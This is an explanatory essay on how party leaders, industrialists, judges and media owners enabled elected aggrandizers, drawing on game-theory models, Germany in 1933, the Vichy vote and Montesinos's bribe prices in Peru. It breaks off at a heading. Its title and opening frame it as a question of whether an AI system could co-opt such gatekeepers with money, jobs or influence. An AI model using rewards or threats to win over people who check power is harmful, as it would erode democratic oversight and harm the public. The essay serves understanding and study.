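# How party leaders, business elites, judges and media owners help elected leaders dismantle democratic checks, and whether an AI could win them over in the same way

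## Who the gatekeepers are and how they fail

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by people who hold power in the state. For much of the twentieth century its familiar form was the coup, in which officers seized the government or a president suddenly suspended the constitution. Today it more often begins with an elected leader who, over some years and largely by lawful means, dismantles the limits on his or her own power. A leader cannot do this alone. Legislators have to pass the new laws, judges have to let them stand, and the owners of large companies and newspapers decide whether to object or keep quiet. Some of these people could stop the leader, and many more could make the attempt much harder, but often they do neither. Their reasons also bear on whether an AI system with money, jobs or influence to offer could win over the same kinds of people by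 the same means.

### The elected aggrandizer

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo calls the gradual, lawful version executive aggrandizement. Elected executives weaken the checks on them one at a time, through institutional changes that leave opponents less able to challenge what the executive wants. Unlike an ordinary coup, the process doesn't replace the head of government. Its defining feature is that each change is made legally, through some kind of vote or by decree of a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. Sudden breaks have become rare. Bermeo counts five cases in the 1990s in which an elected leader suspended the constitution outright, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. An elected aggrandizer is a leader who wins office by election and then gradually weakens the institutions that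 limit his or her power.

The slow pace helps the leader. A new rule on voter registration or district boundaries is too technical to bring crowds into the street, and established democracies change such rules all the time, so a bad purpose is hard to prove. When judges or journalists do protest, the leader can dismiss them as special interests or as remnants of a discredited order. Sometimes the charge is partly true. Bermeo points out that people lose credibility when they defend an institution that has shielded corrupt politicians, and she acknowledges that some leaders dismantle old institutions to deepen democracy. She concludes that piecemeal change may therefore meet only fragmented resistance.

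### What each gatekeeper can block

A gatekeeper is a person or body that can keep a leader who threatens democratic checks out of office, or block a step the leader tries to take after winning it. *How Democracies Die* (Levitsky and Ziblatt, 2018) uses the word for political parties and their leaders. It also fits judges, business elites and media owners, as well as others the checks depend on, such as law firms, since a court can rule only on a case that somebody brings. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of mathematical models, groups courts, party leaders and media outlets as "horizontal" constraints on an executive and treats voters as the "vertical" one. Scholars dispute which kind of constraint matters more.

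Party leaders have the most power to stop a dangerous candidate before the candidate takes office. They can refuse the nomination, expel extremists from the party, and decline to form alliances or share a platform with them. If all that fails, they can back an ideological rival to keep the candidate out. Levitsky and Ziblatt call these five measures "distancing", a term they take from Bermeo. Each can lose the party votes or members.

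After the election the same party leaders still matter, because they supply the votes in parliament. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compared fifteen countries in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* and found that the most common route, with six cases, was "legislative capture". In this route, an executive backed by a disciplined party passes the damaging laws through parliament by ordinary procedure. That removes the legislature as a check and often helps the executive weaken the courts next. A leader without such a party has to bypass the legislature by calling a referendum or seizing powers, and both routes leave more people able to object.

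Judges act mostly after a leader is elected. Before an election, a court may rule on whether a candidate can stand, or convict one of a crime, but its main power is to strike down the leader's laws and decrees. It can also protect the other gatekeepers, for instance by quashing a spurious tax case against a newspaper. This power lasts only as long as the leader cannot replace the judges or add new ones.

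Business elites have money, which a candidate needs before the election and the opposition needs after it. They also have the standing to speak in public and the means to sue, but no formal veto at any stage. Media owners decide how much airtime and scrutiny an outsider gets before the election, and afterward whether the public learns what the government is doing. The two groups overlap. Bermeo notes that in Turkey, holding companies that depend on government contracts own many of the news outlets, which gives the state leverage over their newsrooms.

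Over time all these powers tend to shrink. In *Global Challenges to Democracy*, Roberts, Bunce and colleagues describe a "winner's dilemma", in which whoever wins one round of democratic competition can use the victory to tilt the next. They take the underlying idea from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who wrote that political power brings "increasing returns to scale". It is therefore easiest for gatekeepers to refuse a leader at the start, when there is the least evidence of danger. Levitsky and Ziblatt offer four warning signs (rejecting the rules of the game, denying that opponents are legitimate, tolerating violence, and being ready to curtail civil liberties), but they concede that no test is foolproof and that some leaders govern democratically for years before becoming authoritarian. The paired case studies in *Democracy in Trouble* suggest that democracies survived partly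 because their leaders made mistakes, so survival doesn't always show that the gatekeepers did their job.

### Abdication and co-optation

Abdication is a gatekeeper's failure to use a blocking power it still holds. A judge whom the government has already dismissed therefore does not abdicate by failing to rule against it, and neither does a small party that votes no and loses. Co-optation means bringing a possible opponent into one's coalition by giving or promising something of value. A co-opted gatekeeper usually abdicates too, and may go on to give active help, but many gatekeepers abdicate without being offered anything.

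Levitsky and Ziblatt describe established politicians who, as they lose public support, form an alliance with a popular outsider, hoping to gain his voters' support and then control him. The alliance gives the outsider a respectability he could not have won alone. Each side believes it has co-opted the other, and which one is right becomes clear only when one of them wants to leave the alliance.

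The best-known term for politicians who let this happen is "semi-loyal", which comes from the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz. In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), he placed them between loyal democrats and disloyal politicians, who reject the system or work to overthrow it. Semi-loyal politicians accept democratic rules but tolerate, excuse or ally with those who break them. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2023), in *Democracy's assassins always have accomplices*, turn the idea into a rough test. Loyal democrats condemn an abuse even when an ally commits it, and will join their rivals to stop it. Semi-loyal politicians play it down or say nothing, and will keep an undemocratic ally rather than work with rivals to defend democracy. They are useful to that ally because their respectability provides access to donors and broadcasters and protection from prosecution.

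Linz's own criteria were looser than this. In *Oposición partidaria y (des) lealtad democrática en América Latina (1978-2010)*, a study of opposition parties, Vairo (2017) argues that he never clearly separates ordinary hard-fought politics from disloyalty and relies instead on style, intensity and bad faith. She scores parties on whether they prefer democracy as a system and how radical they are, and treats the mixed cases as semi-loyal. Clear criteria matter especially in hindsight, because almost every compromise looks like semi-loyalty after a democracy has fallen. The label is safest when it rests on a definite act, such as endorsing a leader who has already broken a rule.

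### Five motives

In Grillo and colleagues' model of the gatekeeper's choice, a leader proposes a step that would weaken democracy. A "restrainer", who may be a court, a party leader or another part of the elite, either opposes it (*b* = 1) or does not (*b* = 0). A restrainer who opposes the step loses *c* and stops it with probability *q*, so the step goes through with probability 1 − *bq*. If she thinks only of consequences, she will oppose when *q* times the loss she expects from the step is greater than *c*. She may therefore abdicate without being bribed, either because opposition has little chance of success or because the loss looks bearable.

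Five motives recur in accounts of why gatekeepers fail, and each of them shifts one of these quantities.

Rewards, which need not be cash, discourage opposition because anyone who opposes the leader gives up what the leader is offering. Levitsky and Ziblatt think that many politicians who preside over a democracy's collapse are "careerists who are simply trying to get ahead", and are more indifferent to democracy than hostile to it. A favour exchange is a continuing trade of state benefits for political support or friendly coverage, as when a ministry keeps placing advertisements with a newspaper that keeps its coverage friendly.

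Fear also discourages gatekeepers from resisting. Elected autocrats now tend to use tax offices, regulators and the police against their opponents, according to *How will we know when we have lost our democracy?*, a 2025 opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune. A business owner can see that an audit is possible before any threat is carried out.

Ideological sympathy reduces the expected loss, since a gatekeeper who likes the leader's policies gives up less by letting the leader through. Linz traced the end of many democracies to parties that felt closer to the extremists in their own camp than to moderates on the other side. The belief that the leader can be contained also reduces the expected loss, but that belief may be quite wrong. Levitsky and Ziblatt find it in every alliance they examine between insiders and a future autocrat.

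The remaining motive is the expectation that others will give in, which lowers *q*. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this motive from the others, because an ambitious senator and a frightened one both stay silent. Private letters, recorded conversations and payment records sometimes reveal which motive someone had. Someone who calls the leader dangerous in private and praises him in public is probably not acting from conviction.

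### Why each waits for the others

Most gatekeepers can restrain a leader only if others join them. This creates a coordination problem, in which each person will resist only if they expect enough others to resist too. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used game theory to model this problem among citizens who police their rights against the state. He argued that limits on government last when they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. Officials will do so if they expect citizens to act together against an overstep.

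The same reasoning carries over to gatekeepers, and a small example shows how. The numbers are an invented illustration. Five gatekeepers face an elected aggrandizer, and they can block the leader if at least three of them resist. If they succeed, those who resisted get 10 each and those who accepted the leader get 7, since they too live in a working democracy but come out of the affair with less credit. If the leader wins, resisters suffer retaliation and get −5, while those who accepted get 0. What one gatekeeper should do depends on the other four:

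| Of the other four, how many resist | Payoff from resisting | Payoff from accepting | Payoff from accepting, with a reward of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | −5 | 0 | 4 |
| Exactly two | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Three or four | 10 | 7 | 11 |

Suppose first that there is no reward. If all five resist, each gets 10, and anyone who switches drops to 7, so nobody switches. If all five accept, each gets 0, and a lone resister would get −5, so again nobody switches. These are the only two stable outcomes. All five prefer the first, but which one they end up in depends only on what they expect each other to do.

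This is why common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, matters. Five gatekeepers who each privately think the leader dangerous may all give in because none can be sure the others agree. A joint public statement makes their agreement common knowledge, which five private conversations may not do. Gradual, legal change makes such a statement harder to agree on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses the term "regime uncertainty" for disagreement among would-be defenders of democracy over whether it is under threat and how close the threat is.

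Now suppose the leader pays 4 in advance to each gatekeeper who accepts, and they keep it whatever happens. If all five are resisting, any one of them can switch and get 11 instead of 10, because the other four will still block the leader. Each of the remaining four then has the same reason to switch. The switching stops when exactly three resisters are left. If one of them switched, the leader would succeed and that gatekeeper would get 4 instead of 10, so all three stay, and the two who took the money have no reason to come back. Each of the three is now pivotal, meaning that their choice alone decides the outcome. "None resist" is still stable, and each gatekeeper now gets 4 there instead of 0.

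The reward has removed the margin of safety, so one more resignation or misjudgement would be enough to put the leader in power. It has also given the gatekeepers a new disagreement over which three of them should resist, since there are ten possible groups of three and everyone would prefer to be one of the two left out. If three of them count on the others to resist, the resistance fails. A reward above 3 wins over a gatekeeper whose resistance the others can spare, while a pivotal one would want more than 10. The theory of vote buying examines this gap in detail.

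The timing of the payment matters, because if the leader pays only after winning, a gatekeeper who accepts and then sees the leader blocked gets 7 as before, and "all resist" is stable again. Gatekeepers also have to believe such an offer. A credible commitment is a promise that the other side has good reason to believe, and an elected aggrandizer has difficulty making one because he is asking gatekeepers to help him weaken the courts and newspapers that might hold him to it. A favour exchange partly avoids this problem, since either side can stop when the other does.

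Threats work the same way. With a penalty of 4 on every resister, whoever wins, a gatekeeper gets 6 for resisting alongside the other four and 7 for deserting them, so the number of resisters again falls to three. If all five give in, the leader has to hand out 20 in rewards, but gives up nothing by using threats because there is nobody to punish.

Real gatekeepers are less alike than these five. A judge close to retirement, for example, faces different payoffs from a party leader who hopes to be the next president. Weingast stressed that asymmetries among people who must coordinate are hard to overcome unless someone organises the group. Real gatekeepers also choose at different times, and the others can see what the early ones do. A prominent surrender can therefore lower everyone's estimate of how many will resist before most of them have decided.

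## Germany, 1933: conservatives bring Hitler in and parliament gives up its power

Adolf Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933 because a few conservative politicians persuaded the president to appoint him. In March the parliament, the Reichstag, voted to let his government make laws without it. Different gatekeepers failed each time. The conservatives believed they could control Hitler, whereas leaders of the Catholic party whose votes he sought in parliament had spent weeks warning the public about him. Hitler fits the definition of an elected aggrandizer only loosely, because he came to office by appointment and his party, though the largest, never won a majority in a free election.

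### The bargain of January 1933

Germany's last government with a parliamentary majority fell in March 1930. After that, President Paul von Hindenburg, an elderly field marshal, chose the chancellors himself, and they governed largely through his emergency powers. Meanwhile the Nazi Party grew from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932. That August Hitler turned down the vice-chancellorship because he would accept only the chancellorship. In the November election his party lost 34 seats. *Betting on Hitler* (Ferguson and Voth, 2008), an economic study of the takeover, reports that many editorial writers looking back on the year concluded that the Nazi danger was receding.

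Hitler still demanded the chancellorship in January, but the conservatives had fallen out. Hindenburg had replaced Chancellor Franz von Papen with General Kurt von Schleicher in December. Papen wanted to return to power but had no popular following. On 4 January he met Hitler at the house of a Cologne banker, and their talks helped lead to an agreement to bring Schleicher down. Levitsky and Ziblatt point out that an insider who allies with an outsider before his rivals do can use the outsider's supporters against them. Hitler could therefore get in January, with fewer votes, the office Hindenburg had refused him in August. Papen became vice-chancellor and Reich commissioner for Prussia, by far the largest German state, and obtained the right to be present whenever Hitler reported to the president.

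Alfred Hugenberg led the German National People's Party, the main conservative party, and owned a large newspaper and film business. He was also deputy chairman of the coal industry's political association and sat on the supervisory board of the country's largest steel company (Schönbach 2024, *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*). He wanted to run economic policy, and he got the ministries of economics and agriculture. He opposed the new election that Hitler insisted on, since he expected the Nazis to gain from it. On 30 January he was still arguing about it while Hindenburg waited to swear in the cabinet, but he then gave way.

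Hindenburg disliked Hitler and had already refused to make him chancellor. He wanted a government of the whole right, with enough support that he would no longer have to rule by decree. He kept supreme command of the armed forces and the power to dismiss the chancellor, and he personally chose General Werner von Blomberg as the new defence minister.

The plan to contain Hitler looked reasonable in theory. Only two other Nazis, Wilhelm Frick and Hermann Göring, joined the cabinet. The coalition still had no majority, so Hitler could do little without emergency decrees, which needed Hindenburg's signature. Papen told a doubter that within two months the conservatives would have pushed Hitler "so far into a corner that he'll squeal."

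The conservatives had considered how many ministries the Nazis would get but not what those ministries controlled. Göring also became interior minister of Prussia, so the Nazis went into the March election with control of the largest state's police. After a fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the government cracked down on the Communists. The Enabling Act then removed Hindenburg's main hold over Hitler by letting the cabinet issue laws without the president's signature or parliament's consent. Hugenberg's party voted for it. The plan to contain Hitler depended on his needing the conservatives' support, but they helped him gain the power to govern without it. Levitsky and Ziblatt report that a day after Hitler's appointment, a prominent conservative called the alliance the greatest stupidity of his life. Historians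 usually attribute the remark to Hugenberg. Belgian party leaders refused a similar alliance a few years later.

### What the industrialists did

In *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985), the historian Henry Turner argued against the view, widely held for years after the war, that big business had also brought Hitler in by paying for his rise. He worked from company archives and private papers, and concluded that only "gross distortion" could give big business even a major role in the republic's downfall. The older view had drawn support from the Nuremberg convictions of several leading industrialists and from the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen's memoir, *I Paid Hitler*.

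According to a September 1985 review in The New York Review of Books, Turner found that the Nazi Party largely financed itself. It charged admission for its best speakers, held street collections, and sold its members insignia, daggers and brass knuckles. One meeting in the 1930 campaign made a profit of 10,000 marks, by police estimate about half of what an ordinary party needed for a whole campaign. Large companies that gave money usually gave to several parties at once, and an executive of the chemical company I.G. Farben later called such payments insurance premiums. A second reviewer in The New York Review of Books that November added that most business subsidies went to the Nazis' right-wing rivals. Turner also found only one powerful industrialist on the list of businessmen present at a 1931 rally of the right at Bad Harzburg, which historians had taken as proof of an alliance with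 industry. He traced the list to a single press report.

The September reviewer questioned Turner's choice of source for Hitler's 1932 speech to a Düsseldorf business club. The Nazi press chief gave a triumphant account of it in 1934, but later recalled that the collection at the door had raised very little. Turner preferred the later version, though the reviewer noted that by the 1950s the press chief had his own reasons for playing down the enthusiasm. The reviewer also found Turner's portrait of powerful men with poor political judgment "almost equally alarming" compared with the old story of a capitalist plot.

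Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth collected monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin exchange from April 1932 to May 1933. They counted a businessman as connected if he had given money to the Nazi Party, Hitler or Göring, or had helped politically at an important moment, for instance by signing a petition that urged Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. They counted a firm as connected if a 1932 company handbook listed one of these men on its managing or supervisory board. About one in seven firms, 115 in all, were connected. These firms were mostly large and made up more than half of the exchange's total value.

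In the two months before Hitler's appointment, shares in firms connected to the Nazis rose about as much as shares in other firms. Between mid-January and mid-March 1933, connected firms gained about 7% and the others 0.2%. The gap grew slightly when Ferguson and Voth controlled for size, dividends and Jewish ownership. It shrank to 5.7% when they dropped every firm whose link rested on a disputed individual or only on a meeting held after Hitler took office. They tried 73,815 combinations of control variables, and the estimate never fell below 5.9%.

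Connected firms pulled ahead by about 2% in the first month and 4.5% in the second. Ferguson and Voth think investors doubted at first that connections to a cabinet with so few Nazis would be worth much for long. If so, those investors shared Papen's view that Hitler's position was weak.

Turner and the two economists measured different things, so their findings can both be largely right. A party can finance itself even if many large firms have a director with ties to it. The share prices show that investors expected firms to profit from those ties once Hitler was in power, but they are not evidence that the ties helped to put him there. The standard for counting a firm as connected was also loose, since one sympathetic director was enough and leading German businessmen often sat on several boards.

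Schönbach has since used company archives, some of which earlier researchers could not use, to challenge Turner. He argues that Turner wrongly treated the coal industrialists as minor figures. Ernst Brandi, the one powerful man on Turner's list from Bad Harzburg, chaired their association, and its board included the heads of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, which made about 40% of Germany's steel. Schönbach concludes that these companies did much to finance the Nazi victory, a claim most historians since Turner have doubted.

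There is less doubt about what happened after Hitler's appointment. On 20 February 1933 a group of industrialists and financiers met at Göring's residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise was incompatible with democracy. Gustav Krupp, of the steel and arms firm, then thanked him on behalf of about 25 industrialists, according to a memorandum from the Nuremberg trials reproduced by the Mazal Library. After Hitler left, Göring asked for money. He said the sacrifice would be easier to bear if industry realised that the 5 March election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank, set up a campaign fund of three million Reichsmarks.

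These businessmen could have refused by keeping their money, but they paid a leader who had just offered them the end of elections. A leader can therefore co-opt backers without spending anything if he can promise a future they want. In May the government dissolved the trade unions.

### The Enabling Act and the Centre Party

Hitler put the Enabling Act to parliament on 21 March. It would let his cabinet pass laws without parliament for four years, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed two-thirds of the votes, but the Nazis and Hugenberg's party had won only a simple majority in the election. The deputies voted on 23 March in an opera house, while a crowd of Nazi activists outside demanded full powers and threatened trouble. The bill passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. The Communist deputies were in jail or in hiding.

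The Catholic Centre Party voted yes, but its votes were decisive only in combination with those of its Bavarian sister party. With 538 votes cast, the bill needed 359 for a two-thirds majority. The Nazis had 288 seats and Hugenberg's party 52, which left them 19 short. If only the Centre, with 73 seats, had changed sides, the bill would still have passed with about 371 votes. If the Bavarian party, with 19 seats, had changed sides too, the total would have dropped to about 352 and the bill would have failed. The Centre would have needed the Bavarians to block the bill partly because of the arrests. In a full house of 647, the Communists and Social Democrats would have had 201 votes, 15 short of the number needed to block it, and the Centre could have made up the difference alone.

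Ludwig Kaas, the priest who chaired the Centre, negotiated with Hitler in the days before the vote and asked for guarantees. Hitler gave them in his speech to the Reichstag, promising that his government would not threaten the existence of parliament or the federal states, and that the president and the churches would keep their rights. The act also protected the president's powers and the two chambers as institutions. Kaas wanted a letter confirming the promises, and Hitler agreed to send one, but it never arrived.

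Most of the guarantees were worthless within eighteen months. The Centre dissolved itself on 5 July 1933, and nine days later a new law made the Nazi Party the only legal one. Early in 1934 the government abolished the state parliaments and then the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. When Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the presidency. The Reichstag survived as an assembly of Nazis and their guests. The Catholic Church got a treaty with the government in July 1933, but the government soon began to violate it. None of these promises was credible, and a signed letter would not have made them so, because only the bodies that the act allowed Hitler to bypass could have enforced them.

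### Three explanations that Ermakoff rejects

In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff asks why a party would vote for its own destruction, and compares the German vote with a similar one in France in 1940. His definition of "abdication" is narrower than a failure to block, because the group must also declare its surrender legitimate, as the Centre did by voting yes when it could have abstained. He finds each of the three usual explanations (coercion, miscalculation and ideology) insufficient.

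Coercion was not enough to produce a yes vote. Nazi activists had been attacking opponents for weeks, and the Social Democrats were in more danger than the Centre, but every Social Democrat who could attend voted no. In Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, Ermakoff notes that some of them still hoped for a tolerable arrangement with the new government and saw abstention as a way to keep that possible. He concludes that a threat can also provoke resistance, depending on how its targets interpret it and whether they think their colleagues see it the same way. The Social Democrats' vote does not show whether the Centre would have voted yes without coercion.

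Some deputies later gave miscalculation as their excuse. Oskar Farny, a former Centre deputy, wrote after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known what Hitler would do. Ermakoff shows that the party knew a great deal. Hitler had told a court in 1930 that the Nazis would use legal means to overthrow the republic. In early March 1933 Kaas himself said in a speech that the Nazis were monopolising everything. A confidential memo to party officials described what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy and mentioned rumours that the Centre would be eliminated too. Ermakoff thinks the deputies who claimed to have been deceived had mostly deceived themselves, after they had made their decision.

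This does not settle what Kaas expected from the guarantees. People seldom bargain for assurances they think are worthless. He may have understood Hitler's aims and still hoped to save something for the Church, especially if he thought a no vote would fail or would only provoke an open seizure of power. In that case he judged Hitler correctly but overestimated what his party could get. Papen and Hugenberg made a more basic mistake in thinking that they would be using Hitler rather than the reverse.

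The third explanation, ideology, fits poorly with what the Centre's deputies said at the time. Some historians argue that the party had lost faith in parliamentary democracy and hoped for common ground with the Nazis. But at party meetings on the day of the vote, Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor, called the bill the most monstrous thing anyone had ever asked of a parliament, and three other deputies, Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, declared themselves against it. Friedrich Dessauer wrote to Brüning a few days later that the decision had been one of the hardest of his life. Deputies who agreed with the bill would hardly have agonised over it. Yet none of the Centre's dissenters voted no in the chamber.

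### How the deputies aligned

Ermakoff's own explanation begins with undecided deputies. Each one's position shifts with his guess about what his colleagues will do, because above all he wants not to stand alone. Ermakoff calls the result alignment, which he defines as "making oneself indistinguishable from others" (quoted in *Non-action in times of catastrophe*, Understanding Society's 2019 summary of the book). Alignment is one way for a group to resolve a coordination problem, and it can end in resistance as easily as in surrender. Kaas expressed the wish for alignment before the vote, when he told the Centre's deputies that nobody could take the responsibility of casting an isolated vote and that the party had to "depersonalize" the decision by voting as one.

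In sequential alignment, Ermakoff's term for one of several ways a group can align, a few members commit themselves publicly, others who were waiting follow their example, and still more follow them. He takes the idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who described people as having different thresholds for joining in. Suppose ten deputies are considering a bill. The first will endorse it whatever the others do, the second if one colleague already has, the third if two have, and so on. All ten endorse it. But if the second deputy waits for two colleagues instead of one, the process stops after the first deputy, although opinion in the group has hardly changed.

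Deputies can also align on a position without anyone going first, by predicting what the others will do. They may sound out the colleagues they know, which Ermakoff calls local knowledge. If they cannot do that, they may infer how the rest of the group will react to a public event that everybody has seen, which he calls tacit alignment.

In his formal version of the problem, the deputies can block the leader's demand. If they stay united and refuse, either the existing constitution survives or the leader has to try to seize power without the legal cover that Hitler had sought since the 1920s. If they give in, the leader transforms the state at once.

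The theory applies to both the Social Democrats and the Centre, since each party voted as a bloc, though in opposite directions. It explains why deputies vote together better than it explains which way they vote. The Centre's chairman favoured acceptance, and because the party was so anxious to vote as one, his preference may have been enough to decide its vote. In a group like this, a leader may need to win over only the person the others look to.

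### The French vote of 10 July 1940

After Germany defeated France in June 1940 and occupied the north, the French parliament faced a choice much like the Reichstag's. A bill gave full powers, including the power to issue a new constitution, to a government under Marshal Philippe Pétain, an 84-year-old war hero. Pétain was not an elected aggrandizer, since the president had just appointed him prime minister. His deputy, Pierre Laval, had told members that he meant to align France with the totalitarian states. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, stress that neither the defeat nor the armistice required a change of regime. France could have appointed a caretaker government, as Belgium and the Netherlands did. The members passed the bill by 569 votes to 80, with 20 abstentions. Most of them did not, in principle, favour autocracy, and the Chamber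 of Deputies elected in 1936 had produced a left-wing coalition.

The French parliament met in the spa town of Vichy, where members found it very hard to learn what anyone else intended. Two days before the vote, fewer than 300 of the 847 members had arrived. The parties had collapsed. Members received the text only on 9 July, and they knew their individual votes would be public. German deputies had aligned inside their parties, but the French mostly had to guess what others would do. Newspapers that week were already describing the new regime as permanent, and a member who read them could assume that his colleagues were reading them too. This is close to what Ermakoff means by tacit alignment. But he built his theory on both the French and German cases, so the French vote is not an independent test of it.

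In 2010 Howard Kimeldorf, Ari Adut and John R. Hall published comments on Ermakoff's book. Adut thought that it gave too little weight to coercion and the fear of retaliation in July 1940, and warned against playing down opportunism. His point about fear is worth taking seriously. A few days before the vote, General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, had talked of cleaning the country of the people who had brought it to this state. Laval had mentioned labour camps, and military police surrounded the casino where parliament met.

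In his reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010), Ermakoff accepted that an argument about decisions has to deal with motives. His later article in Politika allows for opportunists. Some members desert early because they expect to gain from changing sides, a few refuse whatever the others do, and most wait for a signal. Fear is harder to separate from alignment than either side of the exchange might suggest. Threats made it dangerous to vote no alone, and because members did not know what the others intended, anyone who voted no seemed likely to be alone.

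Lacroix and colleagues asked why 80 members refused. They used the official biographical dictionary of parliament to identify members whose relatives had held political office before them. They called a political family "pro-democratic" if its founder had opposed an earlier autocratic regime or had supported one of the French republics. Of the 57 members from such families who took part, 12 (21%) voted no, compared with 11% of members without political relatives and 8% of those from other political families. The gap between members of pro-democratic families and those without political relatives was 9.6 percentage points in the simplest comparison and 15.1 points after the study allowed for age, occupation, party orientation and other differences.

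With only twelve votes, a few changes of mind would have altered the result noticeably. Political orientation also made a larger difference than family did. Other things being equal, members on the left were 32 percentage points more likely to vote no than members on the right, and those in the centre were 14 points more likely. Political beliefs therefore helped determine who could resist the majority, though Ermakoff may well be right that most of those who voted yes were not secret authoritarians.

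Career interests do not seem to explain why members from pro-democratic families behaved differently, since they were no less likely than others to hold a post under the Vichy regime. They were about 10 points more likely to join the resistance than members without political relatives, though the estimate is statistically weak. Among these members, opposition came mainly from those with less experience and prominence inside parliament and stronger ties outside it. The effect was also weaker in families that had sat in parliament for a long time. Freemasons, who had their own network and were under attack from Pétain's supporters, were about 12 points more likely than other members to vote no. Members who also had to answer to people outside parliament seem to have found it easier to refuse.

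## Peru, 1998–2000: the recorded price of judges, legislators and television owners

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, legislators and media owners and kept records of the payments. He had the recipients sign receipts and sometimes contracts, and he videotaped the negotiations. He paid mostly in dollars, so the prices of different gatekeepers can be compared. In Germany, the conservatives had received ministries and the Centre Party had received promises, and nobody can say exactly what those were worth to the people who accepted them.

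Fujimori was a political novice when he won the presidency in 1990, during hyperinflation and an insurgency by the Maoist Shining Path. In 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. He then allowed elections again and won a second term in 1995. Courts, opposition parties and private television stayed in place while Montesinos bribed many of the people who ran them. Fujimori was thus an elected aggrandizer who openly broke with the constitution once and otherwise kept up the appearance of following it. The constitution barred a third term, but Congress overrode the limit, and judges on the National Elections Board let him run again in 2000. From 1998 to 2000, the years for which bribe prices are recorded, Montesinos's main goal was to get him re-elected.

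### The records and their gaps

In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) compiled a price list from these records. They used transcripts of tapes covering 66 of Montesinos's meetings, bribe receipts that they got from a Peruvian journalist, reports by congressional commissions, and their own interviews with prosecutors, officials and a former intelligence agent. Some of the evidence in the reports came from Montesinos, and some from subordinates who testified in exchange for shorter sentences. Since such witnesses may lie, McMillan and Zoido looked for a second source wherever they could.

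Montesinos had reasons to film his own crimes. He dealt with more than 1,600 people and needed some way to remember who had promised what. The tapes also proved that the people he paid were guilty too. And because the tapes could have destroyed Fujimori, Fujimori could not easily dismiss him.

Nobody knows how many tapes Montesinos made. A room in Peru's Congress holds more than 1,600, and the public has seen only a fraction of them. Many Peruvians believe Fujimori took several hundred more when he fled the country. If he did, he probably chose the ones that mattered most to him, so the surviving records may not be typical.

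The figures for judges are the weakest. Augusto Bresani, a former collaborator of the regime, published a list of sums without saying where they came from or how many payments each one covered. The receipts record single payments, mostly of $5,000 or $10,000, but not how often Montesinos repeated them. McMillan and Zoido assume that he paid monthly, which a tape confirms for one Supreme Court justice. On that assumption, the documented bribes come to about $100,000 a month. Bresani names 26 more judges without giving amounts. McMillan and Zoido suppose that the 11 on the Supreme Court received about as much as their colleagues, and the other 15 about $3,000 each. These guesses make up more than half of the resulting total of $250,000 a month.

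The figures for legislators are also in doubt. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, said that one legislator, Jorge Polack, had received three payments totaling $490,000. Montesinos did not deny it, but he asked not to discuss it in public because it was a "private matter". That sum is larger than the estimated monthly cost of all the opposition legislators combined.

### What each gatekeeper cost

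| Who took the money | Usual bribe per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest | Over $3 million |

In 1995, a legislator's official pay was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. Montesinos paid Ruby Rodríguez de Aguilar the most of any legislator, $50,000 a month, after three weeks of bargaining in which her husband, a mayor, advised her. He also paid several ministers and six legislators from Fujimori's own party. Most of those six got $20,000 a month. McMillan and Zoido think he had to pay allies because Fujimori had entered politics without a party and had few followers who would be loyal without pay.

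Channel 4, which had the largest audience, received $1.5 million a month, about a hundred times a typical legislator's bribe and five times the combined bribes to opposition legislators. Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. The figures for Channel 5 conflict. McMillan and Zoido say it received about as much per month as Channel 2, but they also list a $9 million contract, which equals six months of Channel 4's payments. Their monthly total of more than $3 million seems to require the higher figure.

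The owners of smaller channels accepted less. The owner of Channel 9 took $50,000 to dismiss two journalists, and the owner of Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favours in court. Payments to newspapers fell in between. The director of the broadsheet *Expreso* got $1 million, and one tabloid charged by the piece, at $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

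Much of the trade did not involve cash. One judge on the elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and funding for his daughter's education in the United States. Media owners also received income from state advertising, which rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. Business elites appear on the tapes mostly as recipients of favours. Montesinos persuaded the head of a large bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed, and solved a tax problem for him in return. He also assured the owner of a Chilean pasta company that a court would rule for the company in a case about a factory. These exchanges gave people who might have complained about corrupt courts a reason to want them to stay corrupt.

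Some economists have defended Montesinos's deals as an acceptable way to restore order and growth. In an earlier draft of their article, McMillan and Zoido reply that police captured the leader of the Shining Path in 1992, years before the recorded bribes, and that the economy grew by only 1.2% a year between 1998 and 2000.

### Buying a majority in Congress

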